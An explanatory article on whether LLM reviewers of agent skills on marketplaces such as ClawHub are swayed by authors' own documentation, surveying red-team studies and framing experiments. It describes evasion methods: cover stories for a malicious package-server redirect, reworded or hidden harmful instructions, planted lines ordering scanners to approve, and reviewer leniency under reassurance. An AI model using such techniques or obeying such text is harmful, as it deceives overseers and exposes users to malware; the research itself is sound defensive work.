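# Can LLM reviewers of agent skills be swayed by the author's own documentation?

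## What does an automated reviewer of agent skills read?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads and follows to do a particular task. The agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, run commands, call web services and send messages on someone's behalf. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched the format in October 2025 with *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). People now share skills much as programmers share code libraries, so their agents run skills written by strangers. Marketplaces, the public sites where people find and install skills, vet many of them automatically. Some marketplaces use an LLM reviewer, a language model that gives a security verdict after reading material that comes mostly from the skill's author.

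Every skill has a main text file named SKILL.md. Here is an invented one:

```
---
name: receipt-sorter
description: Sorts a folder of receipts by month and adds
  them up. Use when the user asks about expenses.
---
# Receipt sorter
Works entirely on your own computer. Nothing is uploaded.

1. Ask the user which folder holds the receipts.
2. Run scripts/sort.py on that folder.
3. Show the monthly totals.
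```

At first the agent sees only the skill's name and description. If a user's request seems to match, it loads the rest of the file. The description therefore determines when the agent uses the skill, as well as helping people decide whether to install it. The agent also carries out the numbered steps, which a person skims as a summary. For this reason, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) call the file "operational text" in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*.

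The line about uploads gives the agent nothing to do. It is a claim about `sort.py`, useful to whoever is deciding whether to trust the skill, and it can be checked only against the script. A statement that a skill is safe is a reassurance, whether or not it is true. Reassurances are part of the skill's self-description, which is everything the author says about it: the description, README file, code comments, and stated purpose and safety measures.

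Many skills contain only a SKILL.md file. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues published a snapshot of 67,453 skills taken on 31 May 2026 from ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. About 20% of the skills included any other file, and about 10% included code. A skill without code can still do harm. In February, VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, described a skill whose file contained no malware but whose instructions led the user to download and run a harmful program from elsewhere.

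### How skills spread

Within weeks of the launch, developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for rival agents. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. On 22 October 2026 it donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had co-founded with Block and OpenAI (Anthropic, *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2026). By then people had published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times, and more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Writing for the foundation in *Agent Skills*, Jones says a steering committee from several companies will guide the standard.

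The transfer consisted of a name, a logo, a web domain and a code repository. The proposed roadmap includes security guidance for people who write and install skills, but the marketplaces are responsible for vetting the skills themselves. Saha and colleagues report that in May 2026 ClawHub had 64,000 skills, skills.sh had 91,000, SkillsDirectory had 36,000 and LobeHub had 288,000. Anyone can publish on ClawHub, though OpenClaw says skills are subject to upload gates, automated checks, user reports and moderators.

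### How many are malicious

Estimates of how many skills are malicious depend heavily on who counted, where and how. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the most demanding test in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two sites that index public GitHub repositories. Pattern rules and a language model picked out 4,287 suspicious ones. The researchers ran each of those in a sealed environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and watched what it did. Two of them then independently read the 762 skills that remained and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. The figure is probably too low, since nobody ran or read the other 94,093 skills.

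A month later, the security company Snyk looked at ClawHub. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed by hand that 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9%) were malicious. They counted all versions of a skill as one but counted copies under new names separately, and they did not have time to check everything their scanners had flagged. The paper also reports that the automated scan produced at least one critical-level finding for 13.4% of skills, but such a finding is much weaker evidence than manual confirmation that a skill is malicious.

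A few busy attackers account for much of both counts. One was responsible for 54.1% of the cases that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues traced more than 40 skills to a single party. A new campaign can therefore change the rate within days. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported the latest count, from the security firm Acronis, in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

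An LLM reviewer labeled 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious in ClawHub's May 2026 snapshot. Koc and colleagues say these labels are automated verdicts, not an estimate of prevalence. If skill authors can convince the reviewer that a malicious skill is safe, each success lowers the count of malicious skills.

### One submission through ClawHub's review

Suppose the receipt sorter's author uploads it to ClawHub in May 2026. Several scanners (automated vetting tools, with or without a language model) check the folder before the skill enters the catalogue.

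One kind of reviewer applies fixed rules, searching the text and code for patterns such as dangerous commands, access to credentials, exposed passwords and installation from untrusted sources. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, combines rules with a language model. It examines the instructions and the powers the skill declares, and issues graded warnings. OpenClaw added VirusTotal in February. The process first computed a digital fingerprint of each uploaded bundle, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. VirusTotal pools the results of about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, so it is best at detecting harmful files that somebody has already recognised.

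The results then go to ClawScan, OpenClaw's review system, where an LLM reviewer gives a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) describes a temporary workspace that holds a copy of the skill, the scanner reports and the metadata. The reviewer can explore this workspace before it decides, but it does not run the skill.

OpenClaw gives a language model the final say because, IT Brief New Zealand reports, someone has to distinguish powerful software from software intended to do harm. SkillSpector reported 173 findings for one skill, but ClawScan still classified it as suspicious rather than malicious. The number of findings can't establish intent, so the reviewer also needs some idea of what the skill is for.

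In ClawHub reviews from spring 2026, the model assessed skills under headings for purpose and capability, instruction scope, installation and credentials. For the receipt sorter, the questions would be roughly whether sorting receipts requires a script, whether the instructions keep to the folder the user chose, whether installation downloads anything, and whether the skill requests a password and, if so, what for. The reviews also covered persistence, meaning whatever a skill leaves behind once its task is over. In *OpenClaw Security Hardening* (2026), a review from 10 May, ClawHub told users to read that skill's scripts before running them, partly because the scripts added lasting rules to a file of standing instructions for the agent.

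The model that reviews skills has changed at least once. A review that ClawHub (2026) published on 30 April names gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the snapshot a month later, 99.6% of the verdicts came from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. The ClawScan release of 17 July also names GPT-5.5, set to high reasoning effort and run through OpenAI's coding agent Codex. OpenClaw's audit documentation from late November doesn't name the model that gives the final verdict.

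The scanners have changed too. The July version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed VirusTotal as "malware telemetry", although that month's ClawScan release had already left it out of the configuration that OpenClaw describes as matching production. By late November, the page had replaced VirusTotal with A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. Its technical notes also list the fixed rules, SkillSpector, and another scanner, Endor.

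This swap replaces one kind of check with a different kind. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub labelled malicious in May, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. An antivirus signature matches a file or doesn't, regardless of what the author wrote in the README. A.I.G looks for vulnerability patterns in the agent's instructions, so it reads the author's prose.

### Who wrote the evidence

Put together, the published descriptions of the review give this list of what reaches the LLM reviewer:

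| Text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| SKILL.md: name, description, instructions | The author |
| README, scripts, code comments, other bundled files | The author |
| Declared permissions and environment variables, installation instructions, package details | The author |
| Further context that the publisher supplies | The author |
| Findings from the fixed rules | A program, from the author's files |
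| Findings from SkillSpector and A.I.G | Scanners, from the author's files |
| Provenance and moderation context | Largely ClawHub |
| The reviewer's own instructions and the form for its verdict | OpenClaw |

The author wrote the first four rows. The scanners' findings are partly outside evidence, but where a scanner uses a language model, that model has also read the author's description of the skill. A convincing README could therefore influence the verdict twice, once directly and once by making the scanner's finding milder. Koc and colleagues acknowledge a related circularity when a scanner uses a language model and the verdict also comes from one.

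OpenClaw describes the reviewer's main question as "coherence", meaning whether a skill's name, summary, metadata, requested powers and actual content fit what a user would reasonably expect. A powerful capability is acceptable if the author has disclosed it, it suits the skill's purpose and the stated use case supports it. Because the author writes both the disclosure and the use case, the author supplies much of the standard for judging the skill as well as the skill itself.

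A reviewer probably has to judge a skill's behavior against its stated purpose, since reading every file in a folder is normal for a backup tool but alarming in a calculator. When ClawHub reviewed a security skill, it noted that the skill scans many sensitive locations. It called this expected for a security tool but warned that it could expose private data. That judgment is sensible if the skill really is a security tool, but a thief could describe a malicious skill the same way.

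Liu and colleagues describe a skill presented as a calculator whose script gives an outsider control of the user's machine. They call capabilities missing from a skill's public documentation "shadow features", and found them in every attack they classed as advanced and in none they classed as basic. Documentation can therefore mislead a reviewer through omissions as well as false statements.

Honest authors also write with the reviewer in mind. One community guide on ClawHub teaches people to publish "with clean security scanner ratings", largely by filling in metadata fields correctly. This is legitimate, and better declarations probably lead to better reviews. But authors on a marketplace write their self-descriptions knowing that a machine will read them and that a good result earns a pass badge, which ClawHub shows when its audit finds no visible issue above low risk.

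An LLM reviewer also doesn't have to take the author's word. In one ClawHub review, a scanning tool's author had repeatedly promised in the README that the tool uploads nothing. The reviewer wrote that the metadata alone could not validate this and that the bundled script needed inspection.

### Orders, persuasion and escape

An author who wants a harmful skill to pass review can use text in three different ways, and a defence against one may not stop the others.

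The crudest way to sway a reviewer is prompt injection, which means putting text in the reviewed material that the model may treat as a command. Such text is common in malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found it in 91% of their confirmed cases, where its main use was to make the agent accept code that a person would refuse. An LLM reviewer reads the same files, so the injected text can reach it too. Injected commands often have a recognisable form that fixed rules can detect. In the review of 10 May, the model judged the skill benign, but a rule found signs of an injected command and ClawHub required human review. The skill was a security tool, so it may well have contained the phrase as an example of what to block. A rule of this kind cannot distinguish an example from a real command, but reassurances in the documentation do not change its result.

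Escape means hiding the harmful part from the reviewer. For instance, a skill may load material from an outside address after the review, or include a file in a format that a scanner cannot inspect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 21% of their confirmed malicious skills, and 2.9% of all skills on ClawHub, relied on outside material that its owner could change at any time. The remedies are mostly technical. A marketplace can read more of the package, watch the skill run, or reject what it cannot inspect. ClawHub rejects compiled Python files, which the current version of A.I.G cannot examine.

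A skill's author can try to persuade the reviewer without giving it commands or hiding the harmful code. The text around the code offers reasons to think it harmless, such as a purpose that would explain the behaviour, a safeguard that supposedly contains it, or a calm comment beside the risky line. Fixed rules are of little use here because honest authors write the same sentences. For example, "Nothing is uploaded" can appear in both a truthful receipt sorter and one that copies every receipt to a stranger. The two differ in `sort.py`, which the LLM reviewer reads alongside the author's explanation.

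## Have skill scanners been swayed by a skill's own text?

Suppose a scanner checks two copies of the thief's version of the receipt sorter, identical except that one includes the line "Nothing is uploaded." If the scanner flags only the copy without the line, the line changed the verdict. Researchers call it a framing effect when the way an author presents code changes the verdict on the same code.

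Scanners have rated at least one harmful skill safe after reading an innocent explanation of what it does. It is harder to tell how often this happens or how much the explanation contributed. Most published tests of skill scanners either didn't compare the skill with a copy that lacked the explanation, or changed more than the explanation between copies.

### A harmful skill with an innocent explanation

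The clearest case comes from *The sorry state of skill distribution*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in June 2026. Its researchers built four malicious skills to test ClawHub's review, Cisco's open-source skill scanner and the three scanners that skills.sh uses. Three of the skills took less than an hour to devise and worked by escape, which is how ClawHub's review failed. The fourth skill did not hide any of its contents.

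That skill claims to set up a programmer's computer. One of its steps makes the computer's package managers, the programs that download code libraries, use an address that an attacker could control. The attacker could then add harmful code to whatever the programmer installs later. The change doesn't look like malware because many companies run their own library server and point their employees' computers to it. Both SKILL.md and the comments in the script presented the address as that kind of server.

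Trail of Bits calls this a prompt injection, but says the text used "simple rhetorical techniques" and did not try to take over the scanner's reasoning, which makes it persuasion.

Cisco's scanner combines fixed rules, analysis of how data moves through a program, and an LLM reviewer. Trail of Bits ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the company considers a relatively strong model for such high-volume work. The scanner reported three low-severity findings and rated the skill safe. Its overall assessment called the skill "well-structured" and said it "demonstrates several good security practices", including checking file paths and storing no credentials.

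In its finding about the address, the model largely accepted the author's story. It described the address as an internal corporate one, warned that sharing the skill might expose the layout of the company's private network, and cited SKILL.md's statement that the address was already public. It noted that if somebody later took over the address, every project set up with the skill would start fetching code from a malicious source. But it did not mention that the address might have been malicious from the start, although it was a valid public domain that an attacker might own. It suggested moving the address into a setting, partly so that other organisations could reuse the skill.

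The other two findings show that the model did not accept everything the skill said about itself. One was that the skill installs small programs that stay on the computer and run automatically, without clearly asking the user first. The other was that the skill's description understates how much the skill changes, so the model had compared the description with the script. It rated this discrepancy as minor, plausibly because it assumed that the author was an honest company and the understatement was careless. But a model's written reasons are not always what produced its verdict, and this is a single output.

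Some of the praise also had little to do with documentation, since the path checks and cautious script settings are features of the code. Tidy code may reassure a reviewer as much as prose does, even if the script is harmful.

Trail of Bits does not report testing the same skill without the explanation. The scanner might have given the script alone a low rating too, because using a company library server is so ordinary. Finding a formulation that worked took hours of trial and error, so earlier drafts presumably did worse, which is some indirect evidence that the wording mattered. But the article does not compare those drafts, so readers can't tell what changed between a failure and a success. Trail of Bits published the finished skill, so another team could remove the explanation and run the scanner again.

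Trail of Bits says Cisco's scanner "reliably" declared this skill safe, but doesn't give a number of runs. Because the researchers kept adjusting the text until the skill passed, their success is almost no evidence of what share of malicious skills with a cover story would get through. It is better evidence of what a determined attacker could do, since an attacker can also run an open-source scanner privately and revise a skill before submitting it. A few hours of work would be worthwhile if the skill then reached thousands of computers.

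The three scanners on skills.sh, from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk, also passed the skill. This is weaker evidence of persuasion, because Trail of Bits shows only their ratings. A scanner might have passed the skill because a language model accepted the explanation, or because no fixed rule matched anything in it. The article reports no result for ClawHub with this skill.

Trail of Bits later sent Cisco a set of changes, including a strict mode that rejects files the scanner cannot read. These changes make no difference to the setup skill, which follows the format and has no unreadable files. Ignoring every explanation would not be enough either, because the same scanner accepted an explanation for some alarming code in Anthropic's official Office skills, and that explanation was probably true.

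### Vouching for the harm, or rewording it

Saha and colleagues tested enough skills to report rates. They built a local copy of ClawHub's review with three stages: fixed rules, an LLM reviewer and a VirusTotal scan. The final verdict was the worst of the three. They started with 100 ClawHub skills, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts), and kept the 47 that were in English and came out clean at every stage.

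GPT-5 then wrote two harmful instructions for each of the 47 skills, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each instruction was one blunt sentence that suited the skill's purpose. An instruction in an email skill might be to treat messages from a certain sender as commands. This produced 94 harmful variants, which differed from the original skills only in SKILL.md.

The review classified 68.2% of the blunt versions as malicious and the rest as suspicious. ClawHub's policy at the time left suspicious skills available with a warning, so nearly a third of these versions would have stayed on the marketplace even without any disguise.

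The researchers next tried four ways of getting the same intent past the review:

| What changed in SKILL.md | Blocked as malicious | Not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the blunt harmful sentence | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| Added an appeal to the reviewer | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| Reworded the harmful sentence to sound harmless | 26.1% | 73.9% |
| Split it into items on a completion checklist | 33.7% | 66.3% |
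| Moved it beyond the part the reviewer reads | 0% | 100% |

The last row is a case of escape. The appeal to the reviewer comes closest in the study to adding a reassurance to an unchanged skill, because the harmful sentence stayed as it was. The added passage contained claims that the skill was safe, kept to its purpose and requested no more access than it needed, along with instructions to the reviewer to set aside its criteria and return a favourable verdict. The passage lowered the share of blocked variants by less than five percentage points, or about four skills, which could easily be chance. Saha and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is relatively robust to direct attempts to influence it.

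Reassurance may still work despite this result. The passage mixed claims with orders, and the claims could have helped while the orders hurt, leaving almost no net change. The fixed rules in this pipeline search for typical prompt injection phrases, and a demand for a good verdict gives an LLM reviewer a new reason to be suspicious. The way the pipeline combines its verdicts could also hide an effect, because a variant that the fixed rules had already found malicious would have stayed blocked even if the LLM reviewer had become more lenient.

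Rewording had a far larger effect. The share of blocked variants fell by 42 percentage points when the harmful sentence used ordinary operational language. It fell by about 35 points with the checklist, and 23.9% of those variants were rated entirely clean.

These figures don't measure the effect of reassurance either, because the researchers rewrote the harmful instruction itself. They removed words that announced bad intent, and sometimes other telltale details. For example, an instruction to send a copy of every receipt to an outside address is almost certainly meant to steal data if it also says to keep this secret from the user. Without those words, it could also be part of an accountant's backup service. A reviewer that becomes less certain after such a change is responding to a loss of evidence, so some of the milder verdicts may be reasonable.

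This problem is hard to avoid with skills. In ordinary software, a researcher can keep the program fixed and vary the comments, but in a skill with no code, the agent carries out the text itself, so softening a sentence also changes the instruction. The only way to separate the effect of the wording from the change in instruction is to leave the harmful sentence alone and add claims elsewhere in the file or in a README. Saha and colleagues also classed the reworded variants as harmful based on their meaning, without running them to see whether an agent would still do the damage.

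The distinction may not matter to a marketplace, because a harmful skill that passes review is a failure whatever the cause. For a marketplace, the rewording results are the most worrying in the study after the escape. They suggest that this review relied heavily on authors using incriminating wording, which few thieves will keep using once they know it gets them caught.

The figures may not describe ClawHub as it is now. The researchers compared their copy's verdicts with ClawHub's own moderation reports, but they warn that the real system may change, and within weeks of their sampling in April 2026, ClawHub was using a much stronger reviewing model. The copy also truncated long SKILL.md files before passing them to the LLM reviewer, while ClawHub's current reviewer can open the whole folder.

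### Choosing between equivalent skills

In another experiment, Saha and colleagues did hold the skill's function constant, but they tested which skill an agent would choose, not whether it would judge a skill secure. They gave the agent a task and two skills for it that worked identically, but one had an extra sentence at the end of its description. The sentence was a boast about the skill's abilities, an instruction to choose it, a claim that its author kept it up to date, or a claim that it was secure and trusted.

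Four models each made 2,000 such choices, and on average they picked the embellished skill 77.6% of the time. Choosing at random would have given about 50%. Boasts and instructions to choose the skill had the strongest effect, while claims about security and maintenance had a weaker one.

The sentence may not account for the whole effect. In the researchers' printed examples, the embellished skill also has "-pro" added to its name, and a model might prefer it for that name alone. One example also lists the embellished skill first.

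Even if the sentence caused the whole effect, a choice between two equally good skills is much easier to sway than a security review. When nothing else separates the candidates, a small advantage can decide the choice. A reviewer looking at a harmful skill has evidence against it, and a sentence that breaks a tie may be far too weak to outweigh that evidence. The experiment does show that models don't simply ignore an author's praise of their own work.

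### Reassurance in real malicious skills

The skills in these experiments came from researchers. The best evidence of what attackers write is VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026). VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills and classed 6,637 as malicious. Of those, 62% contained no malicious code, and the harmful part was a plain-language instruction in the documentation.

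Most of the malicious skills left the harmful instruction or code visible to anyone who read the files, though some authors may have written it to look routine. VirusTotal doesn't say how many did. Skills written that way resemble the reworded variants that Saha and colleagues tested. Of the variants that stayed in the reviewer's view, the reworded ones passed most often.

In 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%, the author had hidden the instruction from human readers. In 56 it came after a long run of blank lines, in 28 it was in a comment that web pages don't display, and in six the author used invisible characters. VirusTotal describes these counts as lower bounds. Such tricks work mainly against people, because a language model that receives the whole raw file also receives the hidden text. However, a scanner that shortens long files may cut off text near the end.

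One of those six skills contained text written for automated reviewers. Its author presented it as a security tool that checks an agent's memory files for hidden characters, but the skill itself contained hidden characters telling the agent to remember to end every reply with a line promoting the author. The file's last line, addressed to skill reviewers and scanners, said that an outside party had audited the skill and found nothing malicious. It falsely denied that the skill changed the agent's behaviour or left anything behind, and told the scanners to override any warnings and approve it.

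That line is roughly similar to the appeal Saha and colleagues made to the reviewer, with false assurances that a skill is safe or has a safeguard, followed by an order. VirusTotal still labelled the skill malicious, but it does not say whether the line ever worked on another scanner or how many other skills contain something similar.

Other skill authors tried to reassure the agent that would run the skill. Four skills with the same name contained a hidden comment with instructions to send the user's access keys to an outside address, described as a standard security practice. An LLM reviewer that reads the raw file would see that justification too.

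These examples show that some attackers write reassurances, but not how many do. VirusTotal decided not to count skills that tell agents to keep quiet about what they do, because simple rules could not separate the malicious cases from legitimate skills that use words such as "silently". Reassurances would be hard to count for the same reason.

When VirusTotal added LLM analysis of skills in February, it said the aim was to summarise what a skill does, not what its author claims it does. This is easiest when the skill contains a script. If the harmful part is plain-language instructions, the model has to work out what the skill does from the same document that contains those claims.

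### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have compared a scanner's verdicts on a harmful skill with and without a reassuring README, while keeping the skill's instructions and scripts the same.

*MMSkillRisk* (2026) is the closest in design, but it studies a different kind of attack. Its researchers ran five public scanners, including Cisco's, on 28 clean skills and 36 compromised variants of them, which carried harmful instructions inside images that the scanners mostly don't check. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the compromised skills. The researchers compared the alerts by hand and found that they were largely the same ones the clean originals had set off. Without the originals, a reader would have credited the scanners with catching some of the attacks. A test of whether reassuring text sways scanners also needs paired skills, but with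 the same harm and different surrounding text.

A test of a README's effect would also have to use the same reviewing model throughout. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, and the detection rate (the share of harmful skills flagged) ranged from 35% to 95%. Differences that large could hide the effect of a README. The same model can also give different verdicts from one run to the next, so each version of a skill would need several reviews.

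Hossain and colleagues report that their system caught all 78 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the other 22. The false-alarm figure is uncertain, because they also report a precision of 0.96, which would mean that about one flag in 25 was wrong. The malicious skills presumably came with their authors' descriptions, so ordinary self-description did not keep the system from catching them. But the researchers did not set out to test whether reassuring text could sway it. They list text aimed at the reviewing model as a weakness and leave it to future work.

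One of their reviews contrasts with the Trail of Bits case. The reviewer, a much smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed a ClawHub skill that lets an agent control a Windows desktop. It noted several safe practices in the skill, including an emergency stop and pauses between actions, but still called the skill malicious with high confidence. One reason was that the author advertised basic desktop control while the skill could also read sensitive information on the screen, so the reviewer treated the modest description as evidence against the author. ClawHub's own review called the same skill suspicious, and the harsher verdict may be wrong, since nobody had shown that the author meant harm.

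A good test would also include harmless skills. If a reassuring README makes a reviewer more lenient towards all skills, it will lower both the detection rate and the false positive rate (the share of harmless skills that the reviewer flags). A marketplace that looked only at false positives might mistake this for an improvement. The test would also need a README of the same length that doesn't mention safety, in case extra text of any kind distracts the model. Researchers have run closely matched comparisons on ordinary code review, where they can keep the program fixed and change the text around it.

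## How far do verdicts move when the code stays the same and the words around it change?

In experiments on ordinary code, rewording the text around a program has changed the share of flawed code that a model flags by about two to more than 90 percentage points. The biggest drop occurred in an older model, with text in the reviewer's own instructions, which a skill's author doesn't write. When researchers put reassurances where a submitter could put them, the effect depended on the reviewer. In a simulated review, fixed reassuring text reversed 16% to 97% of a model's detections, but on two real review systems stock phrases did almost nothing. Descriptions that researchers kept revising until those systems accepted the code nearly always worked, at least on models from late 2025.

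Many of these experiments use pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Each comes with a title and a description from the person proposing it. Somebody has to approve the change before it becomes part of the program, and many projects now ask an LLM reviewer for a verdict. Much like a reviewer on a marketplace, the LLM reads a stranger's code together with the stranger's account of what it is for. Some of the models are also the same, including GPT-5.5, which gave nearly all of ClawHub's verdicts in May.

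The results apply best to a skill with a script and a README, because a README, like a pull request description, has no effect when the program runs. They apply less well to a skill made only of instructions.

The reviewer's task in these experiments also differs from skill review. It was mostly to find vulnerabilities, which are usually honest mistakes that an attacker could exploit, such as a missing check on user input. Whether a vulnerability exists doesn't depend on what the author says about the code. A skill reviewer also has to compare what the skill does with its stated purpose, so the author's words may count for more there.

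### Instructions that call the code safe

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on finding vulnerabilities in 497 files from real projects. Of these, 247 contained a known vulnerability and 250 were versions in which the developers had fixed one. The two are hard to tell apart because a typical file had about 700 lines and a typical fix changed five of them.

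Each model judged each file under five sets of instructions, which makes 14,910 queries. One set was neutral. The others hinted or flatly stated that the code was vulnerable, or hinted or flatly stated that it was safe. The strongest reassurance ruled out specific types of vulnerability. It had this effect:

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told "bug-free" | Fixed files cleared, neutral | Fixed files cleared, told "bug-free" |
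|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 7.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o-mini could not tell fixed files from unfixed ones, with or without the reassurance. Under neutral instructions, its detection rate was nearly perfect because it flagged almost everything, including 96.8% of the fixed files. With the reassurance, it flagged almost nothing, so its detection rate fell sharply and it correctly cleared 98% of the fixed files.

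With the reassurance, Sonnet 4.5 even got slightly better at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones. It flagged 97% of the vulnerable files and 96% of the fixed ones under neutral instructions, but 76% and 55% with the reassurance. Because it flagged nearly every file under neutral instructions, those verdicts could hardly show whether it judged some files worse than others. The reassurance may have just made it more selective.

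The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the reason for every flag on a vulnerable file against the real flaw. Sonnet 4.5 gave the right reason for 42.4% of these flags under neutral instructions and 58.5% with the reassurance. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that it identified the real flaw in about 41% of the vulnerable files under neutral instructions and 44% with the reassurance. For Opus 4.5 the figures are about 52% and 55%. Most of the detections these two models lost were therefore probably cases where they had flagged a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. The same explanation does not excuse GPT-4o-mini's result, because with the reassurance it identified the real flaw in only 8 of the 247 files.

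The clearances are also less impressive than they look, because a file with one fixed vulnerability may have others. The researchers checked 240 flags on fixed files and found that a quarter of them, and more than half of Opus 4.5's, pointed to a different, genuine bug. Some of the fixed files that the models cleared presumably had such bugs too.

Milder wording had much less effect on most models. A suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection by less than two percentage points in four of the six models, including both Claude 4.5 models. It lowered detection by 23 points in GPT-4o-mini and 54 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

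The experiment's main limitation for skills is that all the wording it varied was in the reviewer's own prompt, where an operator such as OpenClaw tells the model what to do. The receipt sorter's author can write "Nothing is uploaded" in a README but can't add it to OpenClaw's instructions, and a reviewer has good reason to trust its operator more than a stranger. The experiment shows that verdicts are easy to move, but it probably overstates how far an author could move them with one sentence.

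### Willingness to flag and ability to discriminate

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of cue that a reviewer might see. The first was the author's standing, such as senior security engineer or new junior developer. The second was how the instructions described the task, for example whether they stressed the harm of delaying safe code or of missing a vulnerability. The third was the verdict of an earlier security check. Each cue had a reassuring version and an alarming one, and the researchers tried two wordings of each.

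The study tested eight models on C/C++, Python and Java code. The C/C++ data had 435 vulnerable functions, each paired with its fixed version. The Python and Java data had only vulnerable functions, 970 in Python and 1,242 in Java, so the study could measure detection in those languages but not false positives.

Their measure of susceptibility is the gap in detection rate between the alarming and reassuring versions, ignoring its direction, as a share of the detection rate under neutral instructions:

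```
               | detection (alarming) - detection (reassuring) |
susceptibility = -----------------------------------------------
                             detection (neutral)
```

Mistral Small 3, a small open model, flagged 64.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when told that a senior security engineer had written them, 87.6% when told that a junior developer had, and 81.6% when told nothing. Dividing the 23.5-point gap between the senior and junior rates by 81.6 gives a susceptibility of about 29%. Across all models, languages and wordings, susceptibility averaged 18.4% for the author's standing, 33.2% for the description of the task and 23.5% for the earlier verdict.

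These averages span the whole distance from alarm to reassurance, but a malicious author would only reassure, so they are not the share of detections that such an author would remove. The share of the gap below the neutral rate depends on the wording. Stressing the consequences of delays lowered detection by about 25 points on average in the C and C++ tests, while stressing the consequences of a missed vulnerability hardly changed it. With the other description of the task, most of the gap came from the alarming version. A model with a low neutral rate also gets a higher score for the same gap. The cue with the largest average effect, the description of the task, normally comes from the operator rather than the skill's author.

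The more important finding concerns what the cues changed. A reviewer's detection rate depends on two things: how willing it is to flag code of any kind, and how well it can discriminate, meaning how much more often it flags bad code than good. Mistral Small 3 shows the difference. These are its rates applied to 100 vulnerable functions and 100 fixed ones:

| What the model read about the author | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
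|---|---|---|---|
| A senior security engineer | 64 | 64 | 100 |
| Nothing | 82 | 83 | 99 |
| A new junior developer | 88 | 89 | 99 |

When the text mentions a junior developer instead of a senior engineer, this reviewer catches 24 more vulnerabilities but also flags 25 more fixed functions. About half of its verdicts are right whatever the text says, which is about what chance would give. A test that used only vulnerable code would miss the extra false alarms, so mentioning a junior developer would seem to make the reviewer much better.

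The same pattern held across 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, with each additional percentage point of detection accompanied by a 0.994-point increase in false positives. The models' explanations also support this pattern. GPT-5.2 missed nine vulnerable functions under neutral instructions and when told that a junior developer had written them, but flagged them when told that the author was a senior security engineer. It identified the actual flaw in only two of the nine, was partly right about two more, and was wrong about the other five.

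Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the cues make a model more or less willing to flag code but no better at analysing it. The evidence for a change in willingness is strong, but the evidence that ability stays the same is weaker because most of the models had very little ability to begin with. A reviewer that can't distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones will flag both at about the same rate under any instructions, so the two rates must rise and fall together. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the better models, flagged 73% of the vulnerable functions and 63% of the fixed ones under neutral instructions. The models saw each function without the rest of its program and had to explain themselves in ten words or fewer. A reviewer that can open the whole folder and check things might detect real vulnerabilities that the cues could then cause it to miss.

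Not every model responded in the expected direction. GPT-5.2 flagged 90.3% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions when told that an earlier scan had found them safe, but only 81.1% when told that the scan had found them vulnerable. The researchers could not explain this reversal. An average effect close to zero can also hide many changes in individual verdicts. The author's standing seemed to make almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall results, but the model missed 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was presented as senior and 15 only when the author was presented as junior. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs.

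The author's standing moved detection by 17 points on average for flaws that a reviewer can find only by following the program's logic, and by about 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Many malicious skills have no recognisable pattern, such as the setup skill from Trail of Bits, which only pointed the computer at an unfamiliar library server. Such skills are probably closer to the first group, where the author's standing had more effect.

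### Stock phrases and tailored arguments

Submitters can supply some of these cues themselves. Shahriar and colleagues tested this in a simulated review by moving the cues into the author details, the description and other text that contributors provide. With all three cues present, Llama 3.3 changed its verdict to safe for 97% of the vulnerable functions it had flagged without this text. The rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for GPT-5.2 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

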